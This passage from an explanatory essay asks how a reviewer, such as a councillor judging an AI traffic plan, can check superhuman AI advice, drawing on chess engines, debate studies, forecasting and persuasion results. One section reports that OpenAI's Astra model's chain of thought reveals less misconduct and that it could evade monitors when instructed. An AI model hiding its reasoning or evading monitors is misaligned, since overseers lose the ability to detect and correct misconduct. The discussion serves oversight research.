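One criticism was enough for the three judges that had benefited. They gave the same verdict 94 to 99 per cent of the time when the researchers left out the later rounds of argument. This is a little surprising, because in the theory of debate extra rounds let a weak judge settle much harder questions. The later rounds might still be useful for training debaters, which the study did not attempt. On the programming tasks, a second adviser who defended a solution was no substitute for a critic.

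### Experiments with an answer key

The experiments on plans used human reviewers, and the larger experiments on debate used AI judges. All of them relied on answers the researchers already had.

| Study | Who judged | How the researchers knew what was right |
|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | 248 people | a correct sequence of actions for each task |
| Ghosh and colleagues | 214 people | errors they had planted themselves |
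| Kenton and colleagues | AI models | published answers to the questions |
| Elasky and colleagues | AI models | software tests and puzzle solutions |

A critic can look for problems in a plan without being given the correct answer, so the councillor can ask for an independent criticism of the bridge plan tomorrow. Some objections may be easy to check. If the critic says the diversion passes under a railway bridge too low for lorries, somebody can measure the clearance. But the councillor would still have to compare forecasts to judge a claim that the shops will never recover.

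The councillor needs cases with known answers to find out whether criticism improves her decisions. Elasky and colleagues advise anyone who wants to use debate to test first whether the critic is better than the judge at that kind of problem. She could collect old traffic schemes with known results and see whether the critic can tell the good ones from the bad. But there may not be enough of them, and an AI critic may have read how the well-known ones turned out. Elasky and colleagues hope that debate will also help with research proposals and long-term plans, but they say their experiments do not show this.

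In a side project, the same researchers used debates to find places where the tests in another programming benchmark didn't match the instructions. So an objection that seems wrong according to the answer key is sometimes worth checking, even when the key is good.

### Other reasons to ask for an explanation

Even if all this is true, people may still want explanations for reasons other than getting the current decision right. Fok and Weld limit their claim to single decisions and name several other uses for explanations.

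One way explanations might help is by teaching people where the AI tends to go wrong. After seeing the AI's highlights on a hundred film reviews, a reader might notice that it gives too little weight to the last paragraph, and start reading last paragraphs herself. She could learn this even if no single explanation helped her judge the review it came with. But she has to find out which of the AI's verdicts were wrong, so this works best where feedback is quick and clear. Explanations may also teach people about the task itself, as AlphaZero's lines seem to have taught the grandmasters about chess.

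Explanations can also help people challenge a decision or hold someone responsible for it. Fok and Weld mention the "right to explanation" associated with the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. They think faithfulness matters little for a single decision, because a person who can verify the answer doesn't need to know how the AI reached it. It matters much more for an appeal. If a bank refuses a loan because of the applicant's postcode but tells her that her income is too low, she will waste time proving her income.

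These uses are good reasons to require explanations, but the explanations people get may not serve these purposes. Someone has to test whether an explanation is faithful, or whether people decide better later without it. An explanation written for the record can also affect the decision. Fok and Weld cite studies in which people trusted an AI more simply because it gave an explanation, in one case regardless of the explanation's quality. In other studies they cite, an explanation shown too early fixed people's opinions before they had formed their own. The councillor could reduce the risk of this by writing down her own view of the bridge plan before reading the adviser's reasons.

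If she approves the charge, she should still publish his reasons, including the weights he gave to cost, safety and fairness. A resident who lives far from any bus route could then object that fairness counted for too little, and the council would have to answer her, even though the reasons won't prove that the charge was the better choice.

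## If engine moves resist explanation, must real plans resist it more?

The councillor's difficulties may seem to follow directly from the chess record:

1. People find it hard to understand why a superhuman engine chose its move.
2. Chess has fixed rules, an agreed objective and cheap checking, which make its moves easier to explain. Real plans usually lack all three.
3. So people will find it even harder to understand the real plans of a more capable AI.

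The conclusion needs a further premise, that games are easier to explain in every respect that matters or that any exceptions are too small to change the result. Without it, real plans could be easier to explain than engine moves in some other respect, by enough to make up for the favorable conditions they lack. Similarly, someone who can't read small print in good light may still be able to read a road sign at dusk, because the letters are bigger.

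The first premise is also a matter of degree. Roycroft studied a perfect table of the ending with two bishops and never mastered it, but four grandmasters apparently learned some of AlphaZero's ideas from examples.

The second premise is only partly right. The three conditions help a player check a move, but they also help an engine find moves that nobody can explain. Because Stockfish can compute exactly what each move leads to, it can choose one whose only justification is that it works against every reply in a tree of millions of positions. A traffic adviser can't compute such a tree for a city. His plan has to rest on a cruder claim, such as that drivers will take the bus once driving is slower, which the councillor can understand even though it may be false.

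### How far ahead of people can an AI get?

Yudkowsky has long used chess to describe what it would be like to face a more intelligent opponent. A novice who plays Stockfish can be almost certain she will lose, though she can't predict which moves will beat her. The wide gap in skill also makes the moves hard to explain to her, because she could work out fewer of the reasons herself.

The essay *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* puts AlphaZero's chess rating at about 3,500 and a grandmaster's at about 2,500. With a gap of 1,000 points, the grandmaster should expect about one win, or two draws, in 300 games.

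Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, doubt that AI will get so far ahead in long-term strategy. They argue that outcomes become more uncertain the further ahead anyone tries to predict, until the best forecaster does no better than a simple rule of thumb. Extra skill therefore helps most at medium range, as with weather forecasts a few days ahead. They expect an AI engineer to be far more useful than an AI chief executive. They also point out that a human chief executive would have AI engineers and advisers, so an AI with long-term plans would have to outdo people who have AI help.

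Barak and Edelman's essay contrasts two ways of using AI to run a company. An AI adviser recommends a decision and explains it by its effect on something people can measure, such as selling a product at a loss to gain market share. An AI chief executive follows a long strategy that has no short justification, so the company has to trust it blindly. They compare such a strategy to a queen sacrifice that nobody can explain except by showing an exponentially large tree of moves, and they think it would rarely be worthwhile in our unpredictable world. If they are right, the chaos that makes long forecasts unreliable also makes inexplicable plans less valuable, and a good adviser would rarely need to propose one.

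Barak and Edelman offer thin evidence for this. In Swedish army entrance tests, men who later ran companies with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, while future doctors had scored about 1.2 above. Barak and Edelman take this gap as a sign that cognitive skill matters less for long-term decisions. But companies also choose leaders for other qualities, and the differences between these groups are small compared with the possible difference between a person and a future AI. A commenter on the essay adds that an AI would need only one long-term strategy to work, so the essay's argument requires all such strategies to be unlikely to work.

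In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that games give people the wrong idea of what AI can do. They say machines dominate chess because people calculate slowly, but few real tasks depend on fast calculation. They think chance limits performance on many other tasks, and that people already perform close to that limit. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially in teams, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

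The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* accepts that chance limits how accurate forecasts can be, but sees no reason why that limit should be the human level. In 1980 an observer might have thought professional pundits were the best possible forecasters. Researchers then discovered superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions, and later found that teams of them did better still. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* objects to the explanation based on speed. Predicting the shape of a protein was not done under time pressure, yet human methods had levelled off at about 40 per cent accuracy before the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90.

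### Forecasts and arguments in 2026

Recent results allow a partial check on the two predictions. In spring 2026 Metaculus, a forecasting website, compared a team of its best bots with a team of ten professional forecasters on 99 questions. The bot team finished 1.25 points behind, a difference that chance could explain. In the previous tournament of this kind, in the second quarter of 2025, the bots had finished 20 points behind. Even in 2026, though, nine of the ten professionals individually beat every bot.

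The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and used statistics to extend the comparison to newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving AI systems with a fixed human baseline. Good Judgment has an interest here because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the institute acknowledges the same weakness and plans a new human round. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that in September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and others came second and fifth.

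These results show AI matching the best people, not surpassing them, so they don't clearly refute Narayanan and Kapoor. *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* considers how much further AI might improve. On its rough scale, an average person scores 0, professional superforecasters about 35 and a perfect forecaster 100. Two rough estimates of where AI might level off are 56 and 65. The author is about 70 per cent confident that AI will end up far better than the best people, but both estimates rest on loose analogies with earlier improvements.

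But the councillor is not a superforecaster. The best AI forecaster is at about 30 on the same scale, so if she forecasts like an average person, she is already far behind it, even if AI never passes the best human teams.

*Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, attributes AI's advantage over people mainly to speed and capacity. In half an hour, an AI can do research that would take the forecaster a week, including reading Ethiopian election results in Amharic. This kind of advantage is easier to explain than a better instinct would be, because a reviewer who could never have collected 200 sources can still open five of them and check whether they support the forecast.

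*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on persuasion with almost 7,000 people. In one, AI systems and elite debaters, including four world champions, tried to change people's views on British policy questions in online chats. The AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did on a 100-point scale. Afterwards, 43 of the debaters practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place, but it still moved opinions 4.1 points further than they did.

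The AI's replies averaged 294 words, against 54 for the debaters, and it wrote them almost instantly. When the researchers held it to human speed and about 50 words a reply, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. In another experiment, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for Save the Children. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction concerned acts against a person's own interests, and they had already noted that people often give to charity willingly, so nobody has yet tested the prediction properly. The experiments give reviewers a reason to put little weight on how convincing an explanation feels, and perhaps to insist on short explanations.

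To judge a plan, the councillor needs to know how much traffic there will be if the city closes the bridges and how much if it doesn't. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year ago that AI did significantly worse on "if" questions than on ordinary ones. Experts consulted for the paper believe AI is still worse than top superforecasters at "if" questions.

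The institute's researchers are studying such questions with Freeciv, a computer strategy game. They can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes. They don't yet know how far the results will apply to real plans.

The gap between AI and the best people currently seems much smaller in forecasting than in chess, and even smaller for the forecasts that plans need. This counts against the claim that real plans must be harder to explain than engine moves, but only while the gap stays small.

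### Familiar ideas in long calculations

Plans might also be easier to explain if they use ideas that people already have. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* argues that even superhuman chess relies mostly on such ideas. AlphaZero rediscovered openings that people have played for hundreds of years. It controls the centre, protects its king and restricts the opponent's pieces, as people do, but more consistently. Human players learned from it to advance the pawn at the king's edge of the board a little more often and to worry less about giving up pawns to restrict an opponent. The essay also argues that much the same would be true of an AI that designs fusion power plants, because the laws of physics will limit its options as they limit ours.

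According to the essay, experts can understand most of AlphaZero's moves, and many of the rest become clear once they play through a few lines. But it counts a move as understood if an expert can give the points for and against that make it a leading candidate, even if the expert can't say why the engine preferred it to another good move, which is what a reviewer usually wants to know. A grandmaster knows that a sacrifice exposes the enemy king and gives up a rook. Both ideas are centuries old, but it may still take an enormous calculation to find out which matters more in this position.

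People who replied to the essay say Go looks different. They also suggest that someone who looked at noughts and crosses, then chess, then Go, would expect more surprises as the range of possible strategies grew.

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, report that a chess network's internal processing becomes less like human ideas as it works towards a move. The network plays at grandmaster level without searching ahead, and processes each position through 18 layers in turn. At four of these layers, the researchers trained detectors to tell from the network's internal numbers whether a position illustrated one of six human ideas, such as control of the centre. In the early layers, the best detectors were right about 80 to 85 per cent of the time. By the fifteenth layer, accuracy had typically fallen to between 50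 and 65 per cent, not far above guessing.

The paper describes the later layers as alien, which goes further than its results. Near the end, the network only has to choose a move, and it may drop information that it has already used. The detectors stopped finding human ideas in those layers, but they did not find alien ones. The study also compares early and late layers of one network, rather than weaker networks with stronger ones, so it can't show that a network becomes less human as it plays better.

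Lomasov and colleagues also tried Chess960, which shuffles the starting places of the pieces behind the pawns. Detectors trained on ordinary chess did worse there, and they take this as a sign that the network relies on memorised patterns. They describe the drop as 10 to 20 per cent, but their table shows drops of about 1 to 12 percentage points.

The AlphaZero teaching study is better evidence that an engine's play can contain ideas that people lack, and it suggests that people can learn some of them. Barak and Edelman make the same point about quantum mechanics, which undergraduates now learn even though it took scientists generations to discover. But undergraduates have years to learn it, and a council may have to vote on a plan next month.

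The bridge plan would probably contain few new ideas. An adviser that had learned from human writing would describe it in terms of tolls, bus lanes and journey times. The councillor would understand every item but still not see why a £6 charge works better than a £4 one, if the answer depends on thousands of simulated journeys. Familiar ideas make both chess moves and real plans easier to discuss, but they don't answer this kind of question for either.

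### Reasons written in words

Stockfish prints a score and a line of moves, but a language model can give reasons for closing a bridge, answer a follow-up question, and rephrase the answer for someone who has never read a traffic study. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, in a text called a chain of thought. If the adviser's chain of thought showed that it had set the weights at 40, 20 and 40 to make the charge win, the councillor would learn something she could not find in the scores.

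In the tests with written chess plans, o3 explained Stockfish's choices. When a language model proposes a plan, the same system chooses and explains, so its text could at least record what led to the choice.

A system that explains its own plan may not do so faithfully. Stockfish has an advantage here, because the line it prints comes from its own search and shows the best play it found for both sides, even if that line explains little.

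In mid-2025, several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a paper that called the chain of thought a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI agents, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*. In September 2026, OpenAI released its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, and reported a "substantial decrease" in how well people could monitor its reasoning compared with earlier models. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the company's finding that Astra did significantly worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on this measure at most output lengths.

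*Astra Is Hard to Monitor* quotes OpenAI as saying that when Astra misbehaves, its chain of thought contains less incriminating information than those of earlier models. OpenAI tested this first without interfering with the signals the model gave its monitors, and then by encouraging it to evade the monitors.

OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* says that models of this class could evade the company's monitors under adversarial conditions, but that this finding comes largely from tests that instructed the model to do so. OpenAI saw no evidence that Astra hides its reasoning inside innocent-looking text, and thinks the risk may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning. In other tests, Astra was also less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions. OpenAI has found that a clean chain of thought is weaker evidence of good behaviour than it used to be, but not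 that Astra routinely conceals its reasons.

Models' reasoning may continue to get harder to read. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026) describes experts' concern about looped transformers, which run the same layers of a network repeatedly so that a model can do more of its work before it writes a word. The experts feared that other companies would copy the technique and extend it until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all, though they did not necessarily think it had made Astra itself harder to monitor.

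OpenAI's tests measure whether the text reveals misconduct, but a reviewer also wants to know whether the plan is good. An honest adviser could write down everything that influenced it, and the councillor might still be unable to follow forty pages of traffic calculations. She doesn't need faithful text where she can check the adviser's reasons herself. She depends on it mainly when she suspects that the adviser is pursuing a goal other than the one she gave it, and Astra's results concern that situation most directly.

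### Asking for a simpler plan

A reviewer who can't follow the best plan can ask for one that is slightly worse but much simpler. The councillor only needs a traffic scheme that is clearly better than the city's current one, not the best possible scheme. Herbert Simon called settling for a good enough option "satisficing". The councillor could ask for at most three changes, each with an effect the city can count within a year. Barak and Edelman's AI adviser would work in much this way, justifying each decision by a metric that people understand.

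A simpler plan can be the better choice even if it would bring smaller benefits, because a reviewer can find more of its faults. Suppose, with invented figures, that a sound elaborate scheme would bring the city £10 million and a sound simple one £9 million. Each has a 20 per cent chance of containing a serious flaw that would cost the city £10 million. If there were a flaw, the councillor would find it 20 per cent of the time in the elaborate scheme and 80 per cent in the simple one, and she would then drop the scheme at no cost.

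| | Elaborate scheme | Simple scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Expected gain if sound | 0.8 × £10m = £8.0m | 0.8 × £9m = £7.2m |
| Expected loss from flaws she misses | 0.2 × 0.8 × £10m = £1.6m | 0.2 × 0.2 × £10m = £0.4m |
| Expected value | £6.4m | £6.8m |

On these figures, she should accept the simple scheme if it would bring in more than £8.5 million. If she could review both schemes equally well, she should choose the elaborate one.

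The £10 million and £9 million figures both come from the adviser, and an adviser who wanted the elaborate scheme could exaggerate what the city would lose by refusing it. The decision-maker can avoid relying on that comparison by asking only whether the simple scheme is better than leaving the bridges alone, but she may then never find out how much she gave up.

A chess player can estimate roughly how much worse a simpler move is by comparing the engine's scores for it and the engine's choice. In a quiet position, the difference may be a few hundredths of a point. In the position with mate in three, Black would have lost the forced mate by playing the natural rook check. Real problems also vary in how much a simpler plan gives up. A city can usually reduce traffic by several methods, while a patient with a resistant infection may have only one drug left that works.

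There seems to be little direct evidence on how much worse real plans get when they have to be simple. The persuasion experiments measured a related loss. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and short messages, its effect on opinions fell by 4.2 points out of about 14. But a reviewer might want an adviser to be less persuasive, and a less persuasive message doesn't mean a worse plan.

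Competition could make even a small sacrifice in performance hard to sustain. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if a person has to approve every decision an AI makes, most of the benefit of automation usually disappears. The person then starts approving everything, or the organisation loses to a less careful rival. Asking for a simpler plan is a milder demand, but some of the same pressure applies. A council can accept a traffic scheme that is 10 per cent worse than the best, but a trading firm may not be able to accept a similar loss if its competitors make money from plans they don't understand themselves.

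A plan can also be short without being simple. "Let the software set the traffic lights" fits on one line but leaves thousands of decisions to the software. When the councillor asks for a simpler scheme, she should look at how many measures it lists, how many decisions it postpones, and who or what will make those decisions.
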